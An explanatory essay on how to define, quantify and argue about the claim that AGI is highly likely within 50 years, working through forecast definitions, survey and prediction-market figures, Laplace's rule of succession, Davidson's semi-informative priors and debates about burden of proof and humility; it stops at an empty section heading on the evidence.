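# How to Judge, Debate and Update on the Claim That AGI Is Highly Likely Within 50 Years

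## What the claim says and how to make it precise

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Researchers have hoped for such AI since the 1950s, and have argued for nearly as long about when, or whether, it will come. Forecasts still vary widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. Others expect it to take decades. The claim that AGI is highly likely within 50 years sounds moderate beside these forecasts.

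Two people can agree that AGI is highly likely within 50 years and have different events in mind. The claim sets no threshold for AGI. Its deadline depends on when it was made, so a claim made in 2006 runs to 2056 and one made in October 2026 runs to October 2076. "Highly likely" could mean 75% or 99%. The speaker may also be assuming, without saying so, that no great war, legal ban or collapse of investment will interfere. Until someone specifies the threshold, start date, probability and assumptions, nobody can say what would make the claim false.

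### Probabilities and dates

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Nick Beckstead, who announced the philanthropic Future Fund's prize contest on AI forecasts in 2022, explained his credences as fair betting odds. At those odds, he would be roughly indifferent between betting for the claim and betting against it. For example, a credence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 in favor, makes $90 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

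"Highly likely" needs a numerical reading because people can use it for quite different probabilities. Someone who means 75% (3 to 1) expects one in four such claims to fail, while someone who means 99% expects one in a hundred to fail. A sensible reading is 90% or more, which makes failure surprising but not nearly impossible. This cut-off is a convention, so it is clearer for someone who means 80% to give that number.

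A forecast about a date needs a probability distribution rather than a single credence. The distribution spreads 100% of the probability over all the possible dates, including "never". For example, 1,741 people had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) by August 2025 on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Their pooled forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by late November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with 1.4% left for dates after 2199. The first three figures are cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date, so they can't fall as the date moves later.

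The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is July 2032 in the Metaculus forecast. The mode is the most probable year, and it can be far from the median. In this forecast, the first 25% of the probability falls within about 27 months, or 11 percentage points a year. The next 25% takes more than four and a half years, at about 5 points a year, and the 25% after that takes more than nine years. So the most probable year is almost certainly well before 2032. A forecaster could say without contradiction that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2032.

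The middle half of the distribution runs from November 2027 to December 2041. Many forecasters prefer an 80% interval, which leaves 10% on either side. For this forecast, that interval would start earlier and end later. A quarter of the probability lies after December 2041, and this long right tail is easy to forget when people quote only the median.

The relevant figure for a 50-year claim is the cumulative probability at the end date, not the median or the mode, and the reader sometimes has to calculate it. Beckstead gave 20% to AGI by January 2043 and 60% by January 2100, and described the shape in between as roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much weight at the start of the century as at the end. If the yearly probability falls in a straight line from 2*a* in 2022 to *a* in 2100, it averages 1.5*a* over those 77 years. Setting 1.5*a* × 77 equal to 60% makes *a* about 0.52 percentage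 points, so the line starts at about 1.04 points a year. The total is just under 20% by 2043, which matches his published figure, and about 43% over the first 50 years. So in 2022 Beckstead took AGI seriously enough to build a funding programme on it, while thinking it somewhat less likely than not within 50 years.

### Four thresholds for AGI

Beckstead's figures depend on a particular definition of AGI. He asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any human who can do any job, a computer program (not necessarily the same one each time) can do the same job for $25 an hour or less. He would also count AGI as developed if AI systems caused a transformation as profound as the one that would occur in such a world, even if people kept some of the jobs.

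The looser rule is close to the idea of transformative AI, which is defined only by its effects and not by its skills. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) traces the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 compared the change he meant to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Ajeya Cotra developed the idea further in her 2020 forecasting model for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often measure it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. World output grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. At 30% a year, it would double in under three years.

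The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), returned to a skills-based definition. The system must be commercially available and able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

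Metaculus uses two batteries of tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) contains the easier one, which includes a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), the mathematics section of the SAT (a test for admission to American colleges), and an old Atari game that the system must learn to explore. The harder question requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. It also includes exam questions, coding, and a task in which a robot assembles a model. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the harder question on a prediction market, repeats these criteria. Both batteries require a single unified system to pass every test.

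It is not hard to think of systems that would split these definitions.

| Imagined system | Future Fund | Tenfold growth | LEAP | Metaculus "general" | Metaculus "weakly general" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people at all mental work and can direct a robot, at enormous running cost | No | Unlikely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap software on general sale; does all office and research work, cannot control a robot | Only under the looser rule | Possibly | Yes | No | Probably |
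| Thousands of cheap specialist programs and robots that between them do every job | Yes | Probably | No, unless sold as one system | No | No |
| Automates research and sets off explosive growth, but people remain better psychotherapists | Under the looser rule | Yes | No | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests |
| Converses, does well on the SAT and learns the game, and does little else well | No | No | No | No | Yes |

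The Future Fund's wording and LEAP's can differ on cost alone, and either cost limit can be the stricter one. A system that replaces a $100-an-hour lawyer for $400 an hour meets LEAP's limit but costs sixteen times the Future Fund's limit of $25 an hour. If the worker earns $4 an hour, a $25-an-hour system meets the Future Fund's limit but exceeds LEAP's, which would then be $20.

Published forecasts for AGI differ by years depending on the threshold used. In October 2025, the Metaculus medians were October 2027 for the "weakly general" system and June 2033 for the "general" one, with about the same number of forecasters on each question. By July 2026, the medians were August 2028 and October 2032. In surveys of AI researchers, the wording of the question has shifted the median by decades.

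The choice of threshold also affects whether people count existing systems as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) assesses the argument that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applies several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The argument held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, human psychometrics or learning efficiency, and the result under economic definitions was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the selecting and scoring himself, so the result is more an illustration than a test. But it does explain how one person can say that AGI is here and another that it is decades off when both are looking at much the same evidence.

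The word "arrive" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues (whose text was mostly drafted by language models, under human direction and checking) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, so we shouldn't assume the same lag for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. If economic effects lag by twenty years, AGI must be built by 2056, rather than 2076, for a 50-year claim about those effects to be true.

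### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional, and some state the condition where readers may miss it. Sarma and colleagues say openly that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement, and that a new "AI winter", a long period of stagnation, is possible.

By contrast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) includes the risk of interruptions in its estimate. It uses a demanding definition, close to the Future Fund's, that requires the systems to be in use at scale already, and it multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Five concern technology and production: algorithms (60%), fast learning (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and a vast expansion of chip and power production (46%). Together these give about 1.1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding derailment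 by regulation (70%), by delay that AI itself causes (90%), by war (70%), by pandemics (90%) and by depression (95%), which multiply to about 38%. The product of all ten is the 0.4% in the paper's summary. If the forecast had been conditional on none of these derailments happening, the same beliefs would have given a figure more than twice as high.

Converting a conditional forecast into an unconditional one also requires the probability of the condition and the probability of AGI if the condition fails.

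P(AGI) = P(AGI | calm) × P(calm) + P(AGI | disruption) × P(disruption)

If someone thinks a calm half-century is 80% likely, and that the chance of AGI is 95% in a calm half-century and 60% in a disrupted one, their overall probability of AGI is (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.60), or 88%. The disrupted case contributes more to the total for distant deadlines than for near ones. A war that sets the chip industry back fifteen years would ruin a forecast of AGI by 2043 but might leave a forecast of AGI by 2076 intact.

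### From "80% before 2100" to a figure for 2076

LEAP's forecast is easy to misread because it carries a different kind of condition. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to a survey from April and May 2026. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it happens at all, and the median was 2050.

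The 2050 median assumes that agreement comes before 2100, which has an 80% chance. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. Since this is below 50%, the unconditional median is later than 2050, and "experts expect AGI by 2050" is a misreading. The same calculation works for the other years given by the published quartiles.

| By | If agreement comes before 2100 | Unconditional |
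|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The headline numbers alone put the probability of AGI by 2076 between 40% and 80%, since a cumulative probability never falls. The 2065 figure narrows this to between 60% and 80%, and a straight line from 2065 to 2100 gives about 66%. The typical LEAP expert therefore seems to think AGI within 50 years is a good deal more likely than not, but not "highly likely" if that means 90%. The superforecasters also gave 80% by 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

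These products are approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose one expert gives 95% to AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, 90% to its coming by 2050. A second gives 80% and 20%, and a third gives 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional probabilities of AGI by 2050 are about 86%, 16% and 15%, so the median is 16%. If the same answers were paired as 80% and 90%, 95% and 50%, and 30% and 20%, the product of the medians would still be 40%, but the median unconditional probability would be about 48%. The error is probably smaller for a large panel than for these three invented experts, but only the individual answers would show how far off 40% is.

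If 2039 and 2065 are a typical expert's own quartiles, as the wording suggests, they leave out the disagreement among experts, and a distribution pooled across experts would be wider.

The event in the question also differs from the arrival of AGI, because a panel might take years to agree that AGI exists, or might split over a system that meets the written criteria. The remaining 20% therefore includes cases where AGI arrives by 2100 but the panel hasn't agreed by then, as well as cases where AGI comes later or never. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary words the threshold differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This wording requires higher performance (top human rather than 90th percentile) but on a smaller share of tasks (the vast majority rather than nearly all the tasks in every occupation).

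### Within ten years and within fifty

People often argue against the 50-year claim by attacking the much stronger claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 or 2036. They point out that this would need several unlikely things to happen quickly, and conclude that talk of AGI is hype. They may be right about the early dates, but their argument doesn't refute the 50-year claim.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are the clearest example of people who doubt that AGI will arrive soon but expect it eventually. Few published probabilities for a near date are lower than theirs, yet they write that AGI is likely and that even their demanding version of it is "rather likely by 2100". Their case against 2043 rests heavily on the need for much cheaper hardware and for factories that take years to build, and these obstacles matter less when the deadline is later. An argument that no machine could ever do certain kinds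 of mental work would instead count against both dates.

The arithmetic makes the same point. To have arrived by 2076, AGI must either arrive by 2036 or miss 2036 and arrive in the forty years after that:

P(by 2076) = P(by 2036) + P(not by 2036) × P(2037–2076 | not by 2036)

Someone who gives 10% to AGI by 2036 and wants to defend 90% by 2076 must believe that, if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, it has about an 89% chance of arriving in the following forty years. If an opponent persuades them to lower the 10% to practically zero, that requirement rises only to about 90%. The defender still has to justify a probability that high, but the argument has to be about the years from 2037 to 2076.

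### A version that could be scored

With the four gaps filled, the claim might read as follows.

> This forecast, made on 7 October 2026, gives a 90% probability that a company will offer a qualifying AI system for sale on or before 7 October 2076. To qualify, the system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at a running cost of no more than five times that of equivalent human labour. The forecast is unconditional, so if war, regulation or a lack of money prevents this, the event has not happened. A majority of the LEAP panel, or of a successor panel that the Forecasting Research Institute names in advance, decides whether the event has happened.

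Someone who cares about robots or economic growth can use a different threshold, as long as they also adjust the probability to match. The version above excludes a system that its maker never sells, so someone worried about secret military projects would want to change it.

It also provides only one test, which may take fifty years to resolve. Someone making the claim can allow earlier tests by adding probabilities for earlier dates from the same distribution, such as 20% by 2036, 50% by 2046 and 75% by 2060. Critics can dispute each figure now, and in 2036 both sides will know whether AGI has arrived by the first date.

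## Choosing a starting probability: the burden of proof and what humility requires

A 90% probability that AGI will arrive by October 2076 is hard to judge without knowing what probability a sensible person would have given before considering the evidence under discussion. A person's probability at that point is called their prior. The further the claim is from the prior, the more argument the claimant needs to provide, so a 90% claim needs only light support if the prior is 85% but a great deal if it is 5%.

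Sceptics usually put this less formally, saying that AGI within fifty years is an extraordinary claim, so whoever makes it carries the burden of proof. Many add that a modest person who can't settle the matter should at least lean toward a late date. Both arguments depend heavily on the choice of prior.

### How extraordinary is the claim?

Karnofsky replies to the sceptics at length in *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay he published in 2021 while co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He defends a probability of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He mainly means AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A straight line between his last two figures gives about 57% by 2076.

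Karnofsky admits that he first found such forecasts too wild to believe, and he tries to explain that reaction. He suggests that when a claim seems too wild but we can't find the flaw in it, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it very improbable. For example, if a founder says her startup will be the next Google, the prior is tiny because almost no startups become anything like Google, so she has to explain what sets her company apart. Karnofsky then looks for similarly simple views that would give AI forecasts a tiny prior.

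One argument for a low starting probability is based on the number of centuries. Karnofsky gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Humans have been around for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, so if the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization could last for billions of years, the chance drops below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answers that people near the beginning of a very long future are unusually well placed to shape it. A 10% chance of the launch of a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100 centuries averages about 1 in 1,000 per century. He concedes that this is still some hundred times lower than his own figure. To close the gap, he points to unusual features of the present. For example, the world economy has grown more in the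 last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people began trying to build AI less than a century ago.

Whether or not that closes the gap, the objection applies to a much bigger claim than AGI within 50 years. Karnofsky's 15–30% estimate requires transformative AI to arrive this century, humans to then stop being the main force in world events, and their successors to become able to found a civilization that lasts for billions of years. Someone who expects AGI by 2076 doesn't need the last two steps, because AGI could arrive by then even if this isn't the most important century.

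A more serious objection is based on economic growth, which has been a few percent a year worldwide for two centuries and has been slowing in the richest countries. AI that automated research might push growth to 100% a year or more, and the objection is that the world doesn't change that fast. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable view and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier. For later dates, he considers thousands of years of history, over which growth has mostly accelerated. A model that extends this long-run trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He gives the projection limited weight because the model fits the industrial revolution badly and economists dispute whether the long acceleration is real. Still, whether such a change looks unprecedented depends on which period of history one considers. The objection is also stronger against a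 definition of AGI based on tenfold growth than against one based on skills, because a machine could match people at office work without doubling the economy every year.

His last reply is about scepticism itself. Many people have believed that their own cause would decide the fate of the world, and nearly all of them were wrong. But if some century really is the most important one, the people living in it will hear the same kind of claim, and a rule of rejecting all such claims would mislead them. This is a good argument against refusing to listen, but a weaker one against a low prior, which evidence can overcome.

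Karnofsky discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, produced most of the reports he relies on. Readers may want to discount his essay a little for that. More importantly, he defends a probability of about 57% by 2076, so even if his argument succeeds, it does not establish 90%.

### The record of failed predictions

The best argument against him takes an outside view, which means judging a forecast by the record of similar forecasts and ignoring its particular details. Most grand predictions fail, and AI researchers have been making them since the 1950s. Anyone who predicted AGI within 50 years between the field's founding in 1956 and October 1976 would have been wrong by now, unless today's systems count as AGI.

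People are particularly bad at predicting when a technology will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, when Moravec published a book projecting the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky's character accepts that AGI will come eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it, but he won't accept a predicted date. People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Some predicted them decades too early, and others said two years beforehand that they were fifty years away. Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent. He expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, and they did so in 2008. But AGI didn't follow, because its date also depended on how fast researchers would learn to use the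 hardware and how much hardware they would need at each level of knowledge, and nobody had a graph of either.

Forecasters may also be choosing dates that sound reasonable. The writer Charles Platt joked that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years after the forecast. When readers of Yudkowsky's essay compared this with a collection of published predictions, Matthew Barnett thought the joke held up fairly well, and Charlie Steiner put the typical gap since 1994 at about 35 years. The gap is still about that long for the LEAP experts, whose answers imply an unconditional median of about 2057, 31 years away, but the Metaculus forecasters have moved their date to within about six years.

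An essayist on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, argued in 2022 that wishful thinking tends to make forecasters place AGI within their own lifetimes. He had almost never seen anyone predict it for 200 to 500 years from now, although 2040 and 2240 are close together on the scale of human history. Some readers recognized themselves in this. Another tried his thought experiment, in which a sage reveals the date of AGI, and reported relief at the late date and dread at the early one, which is hard to reconcile with wishful thinking.

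The record of AI forecasts is better than its reputation. Karnofsky cites a review which found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now exaggerate even the hype of those years. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks. So the field had one long period of overconfidence about AGI rather than a new one every decade. Moravec may not belong on the list of failures. Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, read Moravec as expecting the big effects between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo checked the book and found Moravec apparently predicting that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years. If so, that forecast runs until 2038.

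It's easy to count this record of failed forecasts twice. If enthusiasts would have announced AGI in thirty years whether or not it was near, we learn nothing about the date from their announcements, and our probability should stay where it was before we heard them. Seventy years of research without success should lower the probability, but someone who lowers it again because people wrongly predicted success during those years has used one fact twice. The failed forecasts still matter when we weigh the evidence, because clever people in the 1960s had reasons that looked good to them. Reasons that look good today therefore deserve somewhat less weight than their proponents give them.

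### What seventy years of failure are worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to estimate the probability of an event after an unbroken run of failures or successes. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days, and asked how confident that person should be that it will rise tomorrow. His answer, the rule of succession, is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

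For AGI, each trial is a year of research, and every trial so far has failed. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance of success, *p*. Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the outset. This is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After *T* real failures, we have one success in *T* + 2 observations, so the chance of success next year is 1/(*T* + 2).

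Someone who thinks the problem is harder can pretend to have seen more failures at the start. With one imaginary success and *b* imaginary failures, the chance of success next year is 1/(*T* + *b* + 1), and the chance of another failure is (*T* + *b*)/(*T* + *b* + 1). If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is (*T* + *b* + 1)/(*T* + *b* + 2). To get the chance that all of the next *n* years fail, we multiply *n* fractions like these. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*T* + *b*)/(*T* + *b* + *n*). Subtracting from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

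P(success in the next *n* years) = *n* / (*T* + *n* + *b*)

The number *b* is the median wait for AGI, in years, that someone would have expected on the day research began, because setting *T* to zero and *n* to *b* gives a probability of exactly one half. Laplace's own choice, *b* = 1, implies even odds of AGI within a year of the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that founded the field. A median wait of about one century corresponds to *b* = 99, and about three centuries to *b* = 299.

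After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 50/121, or 41%, chance that it will arrive in the next 50. Those are odds of 50 to 71, or about 0.7. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, which is about 13 times as high. Someone who starts from Laplace's rule therefore needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 13 to reach 90%, meaning evidence that is about 13 times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2076 as it is if AGI won't.

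| *b* | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance by 2076, given none by 2026 | Bayes factor needed to reach 90% | Factor needed to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 41% | 13 | 6 |
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 23% | 30 | 2.7 |
| 299 | 1 in 300 | 12% | 66 | 1.2 |

For example, four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if AGI is coming by 2076 as if it isn't, would raise someone's probability from 41% to slightly over 90%. Someone who starts at 12% would need six to reach about 90%.

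The table shows more exactly who has the burden of proof. Starting from Laplace, both sides do. Someone who says 90% needs evidence that is 13 times as probable if AGI comes by 2076 as if it doesn't, and someone who says 10% needs evidence that is six times as probable if it doesn't come by then. The seventy years of failure can't count as that evidence, because the 41% already includes them. Starting from *b* = 299, the person at 10% needs almost no further evidence, while the person at 90% needs a factor of 66. So people who argue over the burden of proof are very often disagreeing about *b*, or how hard a sensible person in 1956 should have expected the problem to be.

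### Why Davidson departs from Laplace

To choose a starting probability, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on how much effort researchers were putting into AI and whether they had built AGI yet. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asks what that person should have believed about AGI in 2021. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human.

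Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is far too high because the rule's initial forecasts were absurd. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, even though ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. Decades of failure have lowered the forecast a lot, but from an unreasonably high starting point.

He also objects that the result depends on what counts as a trial. Two-year trials cut the chance of success in the first decade from 91% to 83%, and one-month trials raise it to 99%. The choice matters less for a forecast made today. After 70 years of failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by 2076 at about 42% with one-month trials and 41% with two-year trials. Only very long trials change the forecast much, with fifty-year trials giving 29%. This objection is therefore less damaging than the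 one about the absurd start.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year chance by looking at other hard problems. He considers several kinds.

- Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 past successes of science and engineering, with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he gets about 1 in 300 as a cautious estimate and 1 in 50 as an optimistic one.
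- Technologies that transformed work and society. Taking there to have been two in history, he argues that the chance for AGI should be below 1 in 130.
- Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance, we should expect several every decade, which seems wrong, so he caps the figure at about 1 in 100.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians have solved these at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

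He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle. In the formula above, 1 in 300 corresponds to *b* = 299.

With calendar years as trials, this gives only 4% by 2036. But a year of AI research in the 2020s contains far more work than a year in the 1960s. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 would contain unusually many trials. His central estimate rises to 8% with researchers' work and to 15% with computing power. He then combines the approaches, gives some weight to the idea that serious attempts only began around 2000, and assigns an initial 10% probability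 to AGI being impossible.

The result is 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% across other inputs he finds plausible. For 2100 he gives 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. Karnofsky also quotes about 13% for 2060, with a range of 3% to 25%. Linear interpolation between the 2060 and 2100 estimates gives a probability of roughly 16% for AGI by 2076.

An obvious objection is that the starting date is too late. People have wanted to automate their work for thousands of years, so perhaps the failures go back to 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4% to about 0.2%. Davidson replies that a year in the Bronze Age saw very little technological progress and should count for correspondingly less. When he weights each year by economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 is worth about 220 modern years, and the chance falls only to 2.7%. The same adjustment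 would lower the fifty-year figure in the table from 12% to about 8%.

Davidson's report finds that if AGI looked hard from the beginning, the failure to build it so far is weak evidence that it won't be built soon. With *b* = 299, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a drop of less than a fifth. So decades of failure can't justify a very low probability by themselves. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have started from the view, before any research took place, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

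Karnofsky says that these figures aren't much lower than his own, and infers that the detailed evidence doesn't face an enormous burden of proof. That seems fair for the probabilities he is defending. But going from 13% to 50% by 2060 takes a Bayes factor of about 7, while going from 16% to 90% by 2076 takes nearly 50, so someone who calls AGI within 50 years highly likely can't simply borrow his conclusion.

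The prior deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which many people would call the most important evidence. Anyone who starts from this prior should therefore count that evidence in full. But Davidson's 8% and 16% already include forecasts of growth in research and computing power, so increased spending on AI must count in either the prior or the evidence, not both.

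### Does humility mean a later date?

Suppose someone has chosen a prior, looked at the evidence and arrived at a fairly early median date for AGI. A friend tells them to be more humble and push the date back, because they could be wrong.

Yudkowsky has an invented character, Humbali, give this advice and argue for it with some mathematics. The more widely a probability distribution spreads its probability, the higher its entropy. If it gives equal probability to each of 100 years, its entropy is log 100, and with 10,000 years it is log 10,000. Open Philanthropy's biological estimate has a median of about 2050, and Yudkowsky's own median falls well before that. Humbali says that Yudkowsky must therefore be putting more probability into each year, which gives his distribution lower entropy. Humbali argues that a person who admits he may be wrong should spread his probability out, toward maximum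 entropy, and that this would move Yudkowsky's median later, toward Open Philanthropy's.

Yudkowsky answers that the same argument would justify much longer timelines. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a person who claimed to know nothing else might expect to wait about 50,000 more. This is Laplace's rule again, with the count starting 50,000 years ago. That forecast has enormous entropy, but it leaves only about a 2% chance of AGI in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who said this would sound wildly overconfident. He then claims that a median of about thirty years, with the probability spread over the coming century, is as uncertain as anyone could realistically be. But he is no longer maximizing entropy, only recommending his own forecast and calling it humility.

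In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Adele Lopez pointed out that a probability distribution already contains its owner's doubts. If I have thought about how I might be wrong and arrived at a median of 2040, being reminded that I might be wrong gives me no reason to change it. Rafael Harth agreed, and added that if I did learn of a specific error, such as a false step in my model, I should go back toward my prior, wherever that is. If everybody had good reason to expect AGI in five years, a person who lost faith in their own slower model should move their estimate *earlier*. He also gave the neatest counterexample to Humbali. A distribution that is uniform over the next 10,000 years has very high entropy, but it is not a modest opinion, because it gives AGI within 50 years a probability of 0.5%.

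Admitting the same amount of doubt can move a believer and a sceptic in opposite directions. If *b* = 99, the prior for AGI by 2076 is 23%. Suppose the believer's model of AI progress gives 80% and the sceptic's gives 5%. Each then decides there is a 30% chance that their model is worthless, in which case they would fall back on the prior. The believer's probability drops to (0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 23%), or 63%, while the sceptic's rises to about 10%.

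Another commenter, So8res, asked what kind of mistake the humble person is worried about. If they misread an observation, they should undo the update they made from it, which can make them more certain. Someone who thought they saw an object fall upward, then learned it was a trick, should go back to being sure that objects fall down. If they tend to exaggerate one kind of evidence, they should give that kind less weight. So8res thought people most often go wrong because the true explanation never occurred to them. That is a good reason to widen the distribution to leave room for surprises, but surprises could bring AGI forward as well as delay it.

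A deeper problem for Humbali is that "maximum entropy" has no fixed meaning for dates. The future has no last year, so we can't give every year the same probability. Even if two people agree on a limit, they still have to decide which intervals of time are equally likely. Suppose both are certain that AGI will come between one and 1,000 years from now, and both want to be neutral within that range. One gives the same probability to every year and gets about 5% for the next fifty. The other gives the same probability to every doubling of the wait, so that the period from 10 to 20 years counts as much as the period from 100 to 200, and gets 57%. Each has maximized entropy on a different scale, and mathematics doesn't determine which scale is neutral. We can only choose between them by knowing something about how technologies develop, so the humble starting point already contains an opinion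 about the world.

Still, Humbali is partly right. The commenter davidad suggested that people with no model of AI progress would do well to adopt a published distribution, such as Open Philanthropy's. A person's track record can also justify moving their estimate earlier or later. Yudkowsky makes his own dates a little later because he has noticed that events usually take longer than he expects. He is correcting a known error, which is different from spreading out his probability on principle.

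For someone who says 90% by 2076, doubt lowers the estimate, since the priors in the table above are all far below 90%. If their model gives 97% and their fallback is 23%, even a 10% chance that the model is worthless brings their overall figure below 90%. A person who says "highly likely" therefore needs to be quite sure of their reasons, or to have several separate lines of reasoning that support the same conclusion.

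### A median centuries away

The 2022 LessWrong essayist who suspected wishful thinking used the Future Fund's threshold and put the chance of AGI within 50 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it is more than 500 years away at over 25%. He thought that researchers still lacked basic insights, and that nobody can predict when these will come, just as nobody can predict when a mathematician will solve a famous problem.

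A critic asked why the essayist was so confident that the missing pieces would take many decades if nobody could know how long they would take, and suggested that he should be more humble. The essayist replied that humility means having a wide distribution, which he had, and that it doesn't depend on where the distribution is centred, which in his case was hundreds of years away. The critic answered that a median so far off amounts to near-certainty that AGI isn't coming soon, which he called ridiculously overconfident. The essayist responded that a near median amounts to high confidence that AGI isn't coming later, so any argument from humility applies to both positions.

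Under the curve behind the rule of succession, the two complaints are about equally strong. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance of success within *n* years is *n*/(*m* + *n*). A median of 300 years gives about a 3% chance of success in the next ten years, and a median of ten years gives about a 3% chance that success takes more than 300 years. The critic was therefore right that a wide distribution can still contain a very strong claim about the near future, which its holder has to defend. But the essayist was also right that the critic's distribution contained a strong claim about a different period, so neither could win the argument by calling his own number humble.

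The essayist's figures are also close to what a careful person might choose as a prior before looking at any AI system. On the same curve, a 10% chance within fifty years means a median wait of 450 years from now. After seventy years of failure, that corresponds to *b* = 380, or a first-year chance of 1 in 381, which is close to Davidson's central choice. It also leaves a 47% probability for dates more than 500 years away, consistent with the essayist's "more than 25%".

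Another reader then asked the critic why this median in particular was overconfident, since a similar objection could apply to any median. The critic cited what leading AI researchers expected, what the latest language models could do, the Open Philanthropy report, and the steady gains from training larger models on more data. The reader replied that the critic's complaint was therefore that the essayist had ignored evidence for an earlier date.

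## The evidence for and against AGI within 50 years

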